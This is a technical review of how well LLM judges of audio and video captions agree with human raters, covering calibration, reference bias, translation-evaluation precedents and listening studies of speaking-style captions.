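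More examples don't reliably help either. Omar and colleagues tried zero to fifteen randomly chosen examples on five datasets. In most cases the result changed little beyond three to five examples, and only four verdicts changed after the fifth. The exceptions were a dataset about irony, where the number of examples mattered more, and one about synthetic speech quality, where two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen. People barely agreed with one another on the speech dataset (0.05), so a better match with their ratings means little there. Four examples per captioning prompt is therefore reasonable, and problems are more likely to come from the content of the examples than from their number.

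Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, reports the clearest gains, in a test of four small models that check chatbot responses against rules on matters such as privacy and transparency. The models answer four yes/no questions about each response. Adding five annotated examples per criterion raised agreement with the correct answers by 11.8 percentage points for Gemma3-4B, 8.3 for Phi4-mini and 5.1 for Mistral-7B. For Qwen3-1.7B, agreement fell by 0.2 points overall, but it rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. Dussert attributes the falls to anchoring, the influence of examples on later answers.

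The test had only 44 cases. Dussert estimates that agreement on a single criterion, with about ten cases, is uncertain by 15 to 30 points in either direction, so the swings for Qwen3-1.7B may be partly chance. The overall gains are based on more answers but are still preliminary.

### A correction fitted afterwards

Van den Burg and colleagues got much larger improvements from the other kind of calibration, in which they kept the models' labels and fitted a linear map from those labels to the human ones. For most tasks they fitted the map on 100 cases and tested it on 300, and for smaller datasets they used a quarter of the cases for fitting and the rest for testing. They repeated this with ten random splits.

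To fit the map, they write each label as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of that label. Stacking the rows for all training cases gives a matrix $Z$ for the judge and a matrix $Y$ for the human rater. The map is the matrix $W$ that brings $ZW$ as close as possible to $Y$, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large entries:

$$\widehat{W} = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

This looks more elaborate than it is. Because each row of $Z$ contains only one 1, $Z^\top Z$ is a diagonal matrix that counts how often the judge used each label. Write $n_z$ for the number of cases the judge labelled $z$, and $n_{zy}$ for the number of those that the human labelled $y$. Then

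$$\widehat{W}_{zy} = \frac{n_{zy}}{n_z + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ set to one millionth, this is practically the share of cases with judge label $z$ that the human labelled $y$. For a new case, the method picks the label with the largest share, so the map is a lookup table that replaces each of the judge's labels with the one people most often gave to the same cases.

The table can raise accuracy while destroying the information that ρ measures. Suppose a judge and a human rater scored 60 answers from 1 to 5, and the judge used only three of the labels (the numbers are invented):

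| Judge's score | Answers | Human gave 5 | Human gave 4 | Human gave 3 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Before the correction, the judge and the human agree exactly on 23 answers, or 38%. Afterwards they agree on 45, or 75%. But the judge's corrected scores are all the same, so they lose what information the original scores carried about which answers the human preferred. Spearman's ρ can't be calculated for the corrected scores, because its denominator is zero.

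Something like this probably happened in the most dramatic cases. On the fluency of summaries, the three models' accuracies rose from 4.5%, 3.3% and 2.6% to about 80% after the correction. The most likely explanation for such similar results is that people gave about 80% of the summaries the same label and the map now assigns it to nearly everything. On another task, the models had labelled many medical answers "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical", and the map learned to swap the labels, which is useful but only corrects how the labels are used.

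Such cases also inflate the headline figure, an average improvement of 142% across the three models. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 4.5% to 80% counts as more than 1,600%. For Claude-3 Sonnet, the average was 116.5%, but two of the 29 tasks contribute about 103 points of that, and the other 27 average about 14%. The figures for in-context examples are differences in percentage points. In the same unit, the map added 10.4 points for Claude-3 Sonnet, or 5.6 without the two extreme tasks. That is still well above the 0.8 points from the examples, but the gap is smaller than comparing 142% with 0.8% suggests.

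For the captioning study, a fitted correction could make the average scores more comparable with what people would give. It should not be expected to improve the correlations, because the natural choice for continuous scores would be a rising curve, which does not change the order of the captions.

### Why the results differ

The effect of scored examples depends partly on the kind of error the judge makes without them. A lookup table works well when a judge repeats the same mistake. One example per label is a poor way to correct a mistake about how often each label occurs, because it shows every label equally often. If people give 80% of summaries the top mark, a prompt with one summary at each mark doesn't show this, and may even suggest that the marks are equally common.

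Examples are more likely to help when the judge is missing a convention. Dussert found that small models tended to answer that a response complied with the rules even when their own stated reason described a violation. Worked examples of responses that break the rules could plausibly reduce that habit. Dussert also wrote the checklist and built the set of correct answers. If Dussert wrote the examples too, they would have shown the judges how one person applies the rules, which should raise agreement with that person more easily than agreement with a changing group of raters.

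How much people agree with one another may matter for the same reason. In the study by Omar and colleagues, examples improved all eleven models on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90, but made eight of them worse on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, where it was 0.28. If people share a standard, a few examples can convey it, but if they don't, each example conveys one person's opinion. This doesn't explain the results on a dataset of summaries, where human agreement was fairly good (0.60) but examples still made eight of the eleven models worse.

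The studies also measure different things. An example that makes a judge stricter on every item can change its exact labels without changing how it ranks the items, which would change accuracy but not ρ. A ten-point gain in accuracy therefore can't be converted into a gain in correlation.

### Keeping examples out of the test

A validation sample should show how well the judge scores captions whose human scores it hasn't been given. If an example from the prompt is also in the sample, the prompt already contains that caption's human score. Selvakumar and colleagues don't say whether any of the examples in their prompt were among the 200 captions in the human study.

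Direct overlap would have had little effect there. If all four sound examples were in the sample, and the judge and the raters ranked them identically, removing them would lower ρ from 0.816 to about 0.812. The effect can be much larger in a small study. Dussert's prompts used five examples for each of five criteria, or 25 in all if each criterion had its own, and the whole set had 49 cases. Removing all 25 would have left 24 cases to test, not 44. The examples must therefore have come from elsewhere, changed from case to case, or overlapped with the test cases. If they overlapped, some of the gain would come from copying.

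It is safer to exclude every caption of a video used in an example from the test than to exclude only the example captions themselves. Some videos in the captioning study appear in both halves of the data, and several models described the same videos. If the judge's prompt contains one caption of a video, the judge already has a reference when it scores another caption of that video.

A subtler leak occurs when researchers try several sets of examples and keep the one that agrees best with the human scores. Suppose ten prompts each have a true correlation of 0.75 with those scores. On a sample of 200 captions, each prompt's measured correlation would be a little higher or lower by chance. If these chance differences were independent, the highest of the ten correlations would be about 0.80 on average. In practice the prompts would share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller but would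 not disappear.

In results from Omar and colleagues, the best single prompting method, a vote among three prompts, passed in 83 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best of up to five methods separately for each combination raised this to 95. Some of the extra passes may come from prompts that suit the model and task, and some may be luck. Only testing on fresh items could separate the two. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the examples and wording on one set of videos and calculating the correlation on another.

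The examples can also influence the human raters. Most of the rubric's guidance on what the scores mean is in its examples. If the two students were shown these examples when they were introduced to the rubric, they too had seen that naming one of two sounds earns 0.5. Training raters on worked cases is normal practice and makes their scores more consistent. But part of the agreement would then come from giving the judge and the students the same eight cases, and people who had never seen them might agree with the judge less.

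## What raters who read only text can check

A judge and its human raters may agree because they have seen the same examples. They may also agree because they read the same account of a recording that neither of them has heard. In the April 2026 study, each party had this information:

| Party | Recording | Sound reference | Visual reference | Candidate caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | Picture and sound | No | No | Wrote it |
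| AudioCaps annotators | Sound, with word and video hints | Wrote it | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Picture | No | Drafted it | No |
| LLM judge | No | In the sound prompt | In the vision prompt | Yes |
| Two students | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One group of annotators listened to the clips, and a separate group scored the captions without listening. The judge and the students had no information about a clip beyond the reference captions and what they could guess from the candidate caption.

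### What the design does well

Text-only raters have the same task as the judge, so they can catch many of its mistakes in reading the captions. A judge might fail to match "fireworks exploding" with "multiple explosions going off", or fail to detect that a candidate caption has swapped the barking dog and the laughing man. It might also favour long captions, or raise the sound score because a caption describes the picture well. A careful reader with the same captions would notice all of these mistakes, and hearing the clip would add little. Text-only raters are therefore the right people to test whether the judge compares texts as people do.

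Selvakumar and colleagues use the scores for a different purpose, to measure how well the captions describe the recordings. That also requires the references to describe the recordings well.

### The wind in the car

An in-context example in the judge's prompt shows what can go wrong. The reference is "a vehicle engine running smoothly", and the candidate caption mentions a car's engine and wind outside the car. The example scores the caption 0.80, on the grounds that the model invented the wind.

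Nobody can tell from the two captions whether the recording contains wind. The model may have guessed the wind from the picture of a car, or it may have detected real wind in a recording whose annotator thought only the engine worth mentioning. The judge is prompted to treat both cases as invention, and a text-only rater who follows the same rubric will do the same.

Suppose the recording did contain wind, and a second model's caption mentioned only the engine. The second caption would score close to 1 and the first 0.80, so the model that picked up more of the sound would wrongly rank lower. The judge and the raters would still agree perfectly on this order.

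Such errors can raise the correlation as well as survive it. Let $T$ be how well a caption describes the recording, and let $R$ be the amount by which a faulty reference raises or lowers its score. The judge's score is then $T + R$ plus some error of its own, and the raters' average is $T + R$ plus a separate error. If all these parts are independent, with variances $t$ and $r$ for the first two and $e$ for each separate error, the ordinary (Pearson) correlations are

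$$\text{corr}(\text{judge}, \text{raters}) = \frac{t+r}{t+r+e}, \qquad \text{corr}(\text{judge}, T) = \sqrt{\frac{t}{t+r+e}}$$

With $t = 1$ and $e = 0.4$ (invented values), increasing the reference errors has this effect:

| Variance from reference errors ($r$) | Judge and raters | Judge and the recording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Faults in the references can make the judge agree more with the raters while making it worse at measuring what the researcher cares about. This happens only if the faults affect some captions more than others, since lowering every score by the same amount changes neither correlation. The judge and the raters must also react to a faulty reference in the same way. A student who suspected that a reference was incomplete, and so didn't mark a caption down for mentioning the wind, would disagree with the judge and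 lower the correlation between the judge and the raters.

Qiu and colleagues use the same rule as this prompt, that unlisted sounds are invented sounds. Their score for invented content depends on whether a caption avoids content "not supported by the references", so an accurate mention of background noise could count against a model there too.

In the April 2026 study, this kind of error probably makes the main finding, a drop in sound fidelity from factual to counterfactual videos, look smaller than it is. On factual videos, which keep their own soundtrack, an unlisted sound that fits the picture may well be real. The same sound is much more likely to be a guess on counterfactual videos, whose soundtrack comes from an unrelated clip. Wrong deductions should therefore be more common on factual videos and lower their scores more.

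### One listener's account

It is harder to say how often references leave out real sounds. Lahrichi, Ferras and colleagues (2026), in *SonicCaps*, write that most existing datasets describe the dominant sounds and often overlook background ambience, texture and changes in intensity. They had a model write new captions for about 700,000 clips, and told it to include background sounds because existing captions so often lack them. *MECAT* (2025) similarly criticizes AudioCaps and Clotho, whose annotators often wrote generic descriptions of events. Both research teams were introducing rival datasets and so had a reason to find fault with the older ones, but short captions do have to leave things out.

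We can get some idea of the disagreement from clips with several captions. *Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* (2022) scores each human caption against the other four for the same clip. It uses SPIDEr, which averages CIDEr with a measure that compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions. The human captions averaged 0.564 on AudioCaps and 0.573 on Clotho, on a scale that in principle goes up to 5.5. The best captioning system at the time scored 0.465 on AudioCaps, so by this measure one person's caption was only somewhat closer to other people's captions than the system's was. But SPIDEr depends heavily on wording, so two annotators who heard the same sounds and described them in different words would also get a low score.

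*Geo-ATBench* (2026) gives a more direct measure from a listening study in which ten people marked which sounds from a fixed list were present in each clip. On average, each person's answers matched the majority's 97% of the time, but a person who marked nothing would also have matched the majority most of the time, because only about 4.5% of the possible clip-and-sound combinations were marked as present. A coefficient that corrects for this was 0.486, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

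These figures imply that when one listener marked a sound as present, another listener marked it too only about half the time:

$$0.486 + (1 - 0.486)\times 0.045 \approx 0.51$$

Picking sounds from a list isn't the same as writing a caption, and the clips contained overlapping sounds, which are hard to separate. Still, if the reference for such a clip is a single annotator's caption, a model that recognized sounds as well as another person would mention several that the reference lacks.

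References are much more reliable for coarse distinctions than for fine ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?*, tested automatic measures on pairs of human-written AudioCaps captions. When one caption belonged to a different clip, a measure based on similarity to the remaining references matched people's choice 99.2% of the time. When both captions described the right clip, it matched only 64.0%. That measure is older and simpler than an LLM judge, but some of the difficulty probably lies in the references, which may not contain the detail that made people prefer one caption. The judge of April 2026 had an easy task when a caption described barking and the reference described typing, but ordering two fairly good captions of the same recording would have been much harder.

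A reference can also be wrong. In one of the study's examples, the sound reference describes a man speaking as paper crumples, while the visual reference for the same video describes a hand picking up an object wrapped in plastic. Paper and plastic sound alike, and the annotator may have confused them. A caption that mentioned crumpling and tearing paper scored 1.0. If the material was plastic, that caption got full marks for repeating the annotator's mistake. But there may also have been paper out of view, and a reader can't tell from the texts which it was.

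Several captions for each clip would help with omissions, because a second annotator may mention the wind that the first left out. They would help less with sounds that most people misidentify. The hints that AudioCaps annotators received could also lead several of them to the same wrong answer.

### Visual references drafted by a model

For the visual references, which GPT-4.1 drafted, Selvakumar and colleagues give no error rate. Checks of other model-written video captions vary widely.

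*VoCap* (2025) reports that its authors compared captions of 50 objects in 50 videos with the footage. The captions named the wrong kind of object in 12.0% of cases, and got 12.4% of the properties and 15.5% of the movements or actions wrong. Some mistakes were small, such as calling a shoe a sock. *AVCap* (2026) reports a much lower rate. In a manual audit of 1,000 training captions, fewer than 4% contained an unsupported visual fact, an unsupported sound or a wrong link between the two, even though captions in that dataset average 416 words. The two checks used different models and probably different standards, so neither gives a rate for GPT-4.1 on AudioCaps videos, but they suggest that the rate is worth measuring.

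A reference can be accurate but too vague to show whether a caption is right. Three of the printed captions describe the same aerial footage. The visual reference for it mentions a large, historic building with Gothic features, towers and spires. One caption calls the building a cathedral in London and scored 0.8. The other two call it the Palace of Westminster and scored 0.85 and 0.88. The Palace of Westminster is not a cathedral, so at least one of these identifications is wrong. Anyone who watched the video could probably tell which, but the reference doesn't name the building, and the judge counted "cathedral" as correct when explaining the 0.8.

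The same reference ends with a remark about an atmosphere of historical significance and architectural beauty. A judge could take points off a candidate for leaving out the atmosphere, though the footage contains nothing to check it against. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) criticises model-written captions for phrases like "warm atmosphere" because people may not agree with them. It also lists invented objects and misordered events among the errors that remain in unchecked captions.

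A reference drafted by a model may also contain the same errors as the caption being judged, because vision models learn from similar data and may misread a picture in similar ways. Human-written references mostly avoid this risk. If GPT-4.1 and a captioning model both mistake a heron for a crane, the candidate caption matches the reference and scores well. The text-only raters will agree with the judge because the two captions match. Manual correction should remove some of these errors.

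### Raters who can't read the original

Translation researchers have studied this problem for longer. They can ask a bilingual rater to compare a machine translation with the original text, or ask a rater who knows only the target language to compare it with a human reference translation. The second rater works without the original text, much as the students work without the recording.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference changes the scores raters give. They used 100 machine translations from Chinese into English, each with four professional reference translations. Each of four groups of five raters saw a different set of references and scored how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Another five raters, who knew Chinese, compared the translations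 with the original.

The four groups' average scores for the same 100 translations were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.197 for pairs of raters with the same reference, 0.163 for pairs with different references and 0.190 for pairs who read the Chinese. They concluded that references strongly bias raters towards translations that make similar choices. They had chosen sentences whose machine translations resembled some references much more than others, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary sentences.

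Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and disagreed, finding no significant evidence of bias. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) report this result correctly in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, but Kim, Park and Kim (2026) write in *REBEAL* that the reanalysis extends the finding of bias.

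Ma and colleagues found several errors in how the earlier study had calculated its confidence intervals. Once they corrected these, the intervals for same-reference and different-reference pairs overlapped. They also pointed out that the gap between the highest and lowest group averages (0.76) was smaller than the largest difference between individuals who had the same reference (0.97).

That last comparison understates the effect of the references, because an average over five people varies much less than one person's average. Judging by the spread within the groups, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest of four group averages about 0.3 apart. The actual gap of 0.76 suggests that the reference mattered, although this calculation is rough and Fomicheva and Specia don't say whether they assigned raters to groups at random.

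The choice of reference may have changed the scores without biasing any raters. One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average, while those whose reference was "However, not everything is up to you to decide" gave it 2.0. The second reference makes a weaker statement, so those raters may have compared the two sentences quite accurately. A difference in scores can come from raters who are attached to the reference's wording, or from good raters whose references differ in meaning.

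Ma and colleagues tested the first possibility in a new experiment. They had professional translators correct each machine translation while looking at the original but not at any reference. The corrected version should therefore differ from the machine translation only where the machine translation was wrong. Raters scored the machine translation against this corrected version and, separately, against an ordinary reference. If raters penalised unfamiliar wording, good translations worded differently from the ordinary reference would score well against the corrected version and badly against the ordinary reference.

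This hardly ever happened. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for 100 translations from Chinese into English and at 0.854 for 70 from English into Spanish. BLEU, which counts shared words, correlated with the scores against the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. Each human score averaged at least 15 ratings, so we can infer less from this result about what one or two raters would do.

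The exceptions are more relevant to captions. One Chinese sentence scored high against the corrected version but low against the ordinary reference, because the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish data, the machine translation of "A straightforward man" used *sencillo* (simple), while the reference used *sincero* (sincere). Ma and colleagues considered both correct, but the words don't mean the same thing, and the machine translation got a low score.

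So people seem able to allow for differences in wording, and a capable LLM judge may be able to as well. But neither can allow for a mistake in the reference without access to the original. Ma and colleagues expected such mistakes to be rare, but Kim and colleagues later examined nine sets of human reference translations from 2022 to 2024 and found that between 19% and 87% of the segments in each set had at least one annotated error.

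This is probably a bigger problem for captions than for translations. A translator is supposed to convey everything in the original, so an omission is a mistake. But an annotator who describes ten seconds of sound in one sentence has to choose what to mention, so a good caption may leave out some sounds, such as wind.

#### When the original changes the verdict

A 2019 case suggests that the reference can affect a headline result. The organisers of an annual translation competition had raters compare the output of the best German-to-English system with a reference translation written by a person. Raters separately compared another human translation with the same reference. The system and the human translation got similar scores, and the organisers reported that the system had matched human performance.

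In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) found that the machine translation's wording was much closer to the reference than the human translation's (BLEU scores of 35.9 and 21.9). When two professional translators compared both texts with the German original, they preferred the human translation, one by 46% to 34% and the other by 57% to 35%. Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have contributed to the claim being reassessed. However, the new evaluation also differed in using professional translators and giving them more context. A third rater, who was not a translator, saw the same material and preferred the machine translation by 66% to 19%, so expertise made a large difference too.

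There is also evidence that raters can assess translations without seeing the original. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators score English-to-Portuguese translations without the original or a reference, then score them again a week later with the original. When the translators rated a single system, the average rating was 3.7 without the original and 3.8 with it. Picinini and Castilho judged that 325 of the 333 errors, or 98%, were detectable from the Portuguese alone.

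Some individual results changed much more than the averages. One translator marked 6 errors without the original and 17 with it. The texts were also short (41 sentences in that test), and the raters were experts who could read whole documents. More importantly, readers can spot many translation errors without the original. One system used three different Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China, which a reader can notice without the English. Readers usually can't spot an invented sound from the text alone, because "the sound of the wind outside" reads equally well whether or not there was any wind.

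### Replacing the source

Giving a scorer the original doesn't guarantee that the scorer will use it much. In August 2026, Gain and colleagues tested three automatic measures that take the original text (the source), the machine translation and a reference. They started with a good translation $g$, its source $s$ and its reference $r$. They then replaced the source with an unrelated one, $s'$, and measured how far the score $M$ fell. They did the same with an unrelated reference, $r'$:

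$$\Delta_{\text{source}} = M(s,g,r) - M(s',g,r), \qquad \Delta_{\text{reference}} = M(s,g,r) - M(s,g,r')$$

The first replacement makes the translation wrong, since it no longer has anything to do with the source. After the second, it is still a correct translation and only the reference is wrong. A measure that mainly checked faithfulness to the source would therefore react more strongly to the first. These are the average changes over 6,902 examples in 14 translation directions:

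| Measure | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.042 | 0.435 | 10.43 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.408 | 0.610 | 1.50 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 9.24 | 12.36 | 1.34 |

(MetricX uses a different scale on which higher is worse, so its figures are increases.)

COMET, a widely used measure from 2020, gave the intact examples an average score of 0.88 and still gave them 0.84 when the source was replaced with an unrelated one. Replacing the reference had a larger effect than replacing the source in 99.5% of the examples. The two newer measures used the source much more, and MetricX relied on the source and the reference about equally for translations out of English. All three measures relied more on the reference overall, but COMET's ratio of ten is not typical of all such measures.

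These are trained scoring models, not LLM judges. For LLM judges, Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked translation systems slightly less accurately when it received both the source and the reference (0.876) than when it received only the reference (0.891). A newer model might make better use of the source, but the experiment suggests that adding the recording to a caption judge's input is not enough, and that researchers should also test whether the recording affects the scores.

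In such a test, replacing the soundtrack but keeping the captions cannot change the score given by a judge or a human rater that reads only text. Suppose a data error had left every counterfactual video in the April 2026 study with the sound captions of its original soundtrack. The captioning models often described the sounds that the picture suggested, so many of their captions would have matched these outdated references. The judge and the students would have given those captions high scores, ρ might have been just as high, and the models would have appeared to use soundtracks that they had largely ignored.

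## Testing a text-reading judge against people who hear the recording

Someone listening to the clips would soon notice that the captions described the wrong soundtrack. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, October 2026) compared LLM judges with people who could listen. Its captions describe how a person speaks, including pitch, accent, pace and emotion.

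### Judges with labels, listeners with sound

The judges were the open-weight language models Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. They read each caption and scored from 1 to 10 how well it matched the recording's metadata, a set of labels describing the recording. For a recording of a woman expressing amazement, the labels include "high-pitched", "nasal", "american", "measured speed" and "awed". Human annotators had labelled some recordings in the underlying collection, and software had labelled the rest. Each judge scored every caption three times, and the researchers averaged each caption's nine scores.

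The listeners heard the speech but did not see the metadata. For each clip, they read two captions from different systems, in random order, and chose the one that better described the speaking style. They could not choose a tie. Chandra and colleagues preferred this forced choice to a 1–10 rating partly because people use such scales differently.

The study used 100 caption pairs from 14 systems. Thirteen were captioning models, and the fourteenth was a set of "oracle" captions that a language model wrote directly from the metadata. The researchers say they over-sampled near-ties, pairs that the judges scored similarly, because ranking errors are most likely there. Fifteen people judged all 100 pairs, along with eight attention checks with known answers. The researchers excluded two people for getting fewer than six checks right, which left 13 listeners and 1,300 votes.

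### How often the judges matched the majority

On average, two of the 13 listeners chose the same caption 67.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.347. All 13 listeners agreed on only 11 caption pairs, and the vote was close on 45.

The judge panel preferred the same caption as the majority on 85 of 99 pairs, or 85.9% (95% interval 77.8 to 91.9%). It gave both captions the same score on the one remaining pair.

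The panel could agree with the majority more often than the listeners agreed with one another because individual differences partly cancel out in a group of 13. If $k$ listeners choose the winning caption, the share of listener pairs that agree is

$$1-\frac{k(13-k)}{78}$$

This can average 67.3% only if at most about 82% of the individual votes went to the winning captions. So the panel matched the majority more often than a typical listener did, even though each listener's vote counted towards that majority.

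Individually, the three judges reached 82.3 to 84.8% agreement, excluding ties. Qwen3-32B gave both captions the same average score on 35 of the 100 pairs. Breaking those ties at random would have lowered its agreement from 83.1% to about 71.5%. The other two judges tied much less often and would have stayed above 80%.

Agreement rose with the gap between the panel's two scores. Chandra and colleagues divided the range of gaps into five equal parts:

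| Gap between the two scores | Pairs | Panel matched the majority | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (near-ties) | 15 | 11 | 73.3% |
| Small | 20 | 16 | 80.0% |
| Medium | 24 | 21 | 87.5% |
| Large | 25 | 23 | 92.0% |
| Largest | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

This pattern suggests that preferences are more reliable when the gap is large. But the top and bottom rows differ by only three pairs, and 11 out of 15 is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.12). A standard trend test across the five rows gives p ≈ 0.05. The researchers also describe a regression on all 1,300 votes, which would be more sensitive, but they don't report its slope.

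The overall 85.9% agreement depends on the mix of pairs. Despite the over-sampling, near-ties make up only 15 of the 99 pairs, fewer than either medium or large gaps. A comparison of two similar systems would probably include more near-ties, so agreement should be lower.

### Ranking systems and judging single captions

Chandra and colleagues also used the votes to rank the 14 systems. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that listeners prefer its caption to one from system $j$ with probability

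$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

They compared this ranking with the one from the judges' average scores. Spearman's ρ was 0.895 and Kendall's τ was 0.780, which means the two rankings put 81 of the 91 pairs of systems in the same order.

This is a system-level correlation, so it measures how well the judges order systems by average quality. An item-level correlation would measure how well they order individual captions. The system-level correlation is often higher because averaging cancels out errors. Suppose system A is better than system B, but the judge picks A's caption on only 60% of clips, and its errors are independent across clips. Over 100 clips, A will still win more than half the comparisons about 97% of the time.

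Averaging doesn't cancel an error that always favours the same system. If the judge likes long captions and B writes long ones, more clips only make the wrong ranking more certain. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, measured both levels for detailed image captions. Their annotators saw the image and chose between two captions, or called a tie, 6,522 times in all. The researchers then compared several automatic scorers with these choices:

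| Scorer | Information besides the captions | Agreement on single pairs | ρ across systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | Image | 68.3% | Not reported |
| Caption length | None | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | Reference caption | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| VDC-Score | Reference caption | 55.7% | 0.890 |
| GPT-4o | Image | 62.8% | 0.930 |

VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and answers, and a language model checks the candidate caption against them. It did slightly worse on single pairs than always preferring the longer caption, but it ranked the systems much better, probably because its errors were spread more evenly across them. METEOR's estimates of each system's win rate were off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o.

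A more extreme example comes from search engines. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) tested a rule that labels every document without a human judgment as irrelevant. The rule's labels agreed with human labels less than expected by chance (α = −0.34), yet the rule's ranking of search systems correlated with the ranking from human labels at ρ = 0.70, partly because the rule's ranking also used an initial set of human judgments.

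#### Why 14 systems leave so much uncertainty

An approximate 95% interval for ρ with $n$ ranked systems is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}\right)$$

Chandra and colleagues don't report an interval, but for ρ = 0.895 and 14 systems this formula gives about 0.63 to 0.97. The same ρ from 200 individual captions would give about 0.86 to 0.92. The 1,300 votes don't change $n$, because the coefficient compares two lists of 14 ranks. More votes would make the listeners' ranking more precise but would not show how well the judges perform on other systems.

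Reversing the order of a few pairs of systems can change Kendall's τ noticeably. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems. Two judges reached a τ of 0.889 and two reached 0.667, a gap equivalent to reversing four of the 36 pairs of systems. The fifth reached 0.167. Agreement on single verdicts was weak, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.217.

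#### The systems at the top

In the speaking-style study, the same five systems came last in both rankings, so the rankings agree on all 45 pairs that match one of these five with one of the other nine. All ten reversals are among the remaining 46 pairs, where systems are closer in rank. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns about this effect in search evaluation, where a more varied set of systems can raise the correlation even if the judge is poor at telling the best ones apart.

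The reversals at the top affect one of the study's main conclusions. The judges placed MOSS-Audio, a general-purpose model, fifth with an average score of 6.32. The oracle captions (9.86) and three versions of another model, SALMONN, that the researchers trained on speaking-style captions (7.01 to 7.35) ranked higher. The listeners ranked MOSS-Audio first, so their votes don't support the conclusion that the trained models describe speech better than the best general-purpose model. The votes do support the finding that the training improved SALMONN, because the original version was among the bottom five in both rankings and the trained versions were not.

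The trained models may have had an advantage with the judges, because they had learned from captions based on the same kind of metadata that the judges used as a reference. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On speech from another collection, with different reference descriptions, the trained versions scored 6.25 to 6.30, about the same as the original SALMONN at 6.28, and MOSS-Audio scored highest at 6.70.

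The listeners' ranking of the top systems is also tentative, because each system appeared in only about 14 of the 100 pairs on average and the intervals for MOSS-Audio and the oracle captions overlap heavily. Still, listeners could plausibly like a model's caption at least as much as one written from the reference data. Lahrichi and colleagues found that people rating captions against the audio preferred their model-written captions to the human ones in AudioCaps.

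### Captions with deliberate flaws

The listening study tested only the groundedness score, which measures how well a caption matches the metadata. The judges also scored hallucination (unsupported claims) and how well a caption followed its instruction, for example to describe only the emotion. To test all three scores, Chandra and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 2 27B, produce flawed captions for 434 recordings. There were five kinds of flaw, with 86 or 87 captions of each:

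| Kind | What is wrong with the caption | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inversion | It gets the gender, accent or pitch wrong in otherwise fluent text | High hallucination score, but the smallest effect on groundedness |
| Instruction parroting | It repeats the instruction without describing the voice | Instruction-following fell from about 9.0 to 2.59 |
| Verbosity masking | It is long and ornate but makes no claim that can be checked | Groundedness fell, and instruction-following fell moderately |
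| Hedged hallucination | It makes false claims behind phrases such as "may suggest" | Groundedness fell by 7.46 points, but the hallucination score did not consistently catch it |
| Cross-speaker swap | It is a real caption of a different speaker | Groundedness fell by 6.41 points, and the hallucination score was high |

The hallucination score was therefore unreliable on the hedged captions, which the researchers had designed to test it. For this score, the judge is prompted to be lenient towards reasonable inferences and plausible details, and a false claim with "may" in front of it can look like an inference. A developer who tracked only this score might reward a model for hedging its mistakes.

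It is also odd that plainly wrong attributes affected groundedness the least. One possible reason is that the prompt asks the judge to rate several attributes and average the ratings, so a caption that gets only the speaker's gender wrong can still score fairly high.

These results come from a single run of Qwen3-32B, not the full panel. More importantly, the flaws are departures from the metadata, so the test can't reveal mistakes in the metadata. *MECAT* reports a similar test with the same limitation. Its judge gave the highest average scores to rephrased references, lower scores to vague descriptions, and the lowest to references taken from other clips.

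### What listening adds and what it costs

People who hear the recording can catch errors in the reference metadata that text-only raters and the judge both rely on. But when listeners reject the caption that the judge prefers, the cause may be hard to identify. The judge may have misread the caption, the metadata may be wrong, or the listeners may have responded to something the metadata doesn't cover. For example, the groundedness prompt limits the judge to gender, accent, pitch, speaking rate, background noise and emotion, so a caption gets little credit for describing the speaker's rhythm well.

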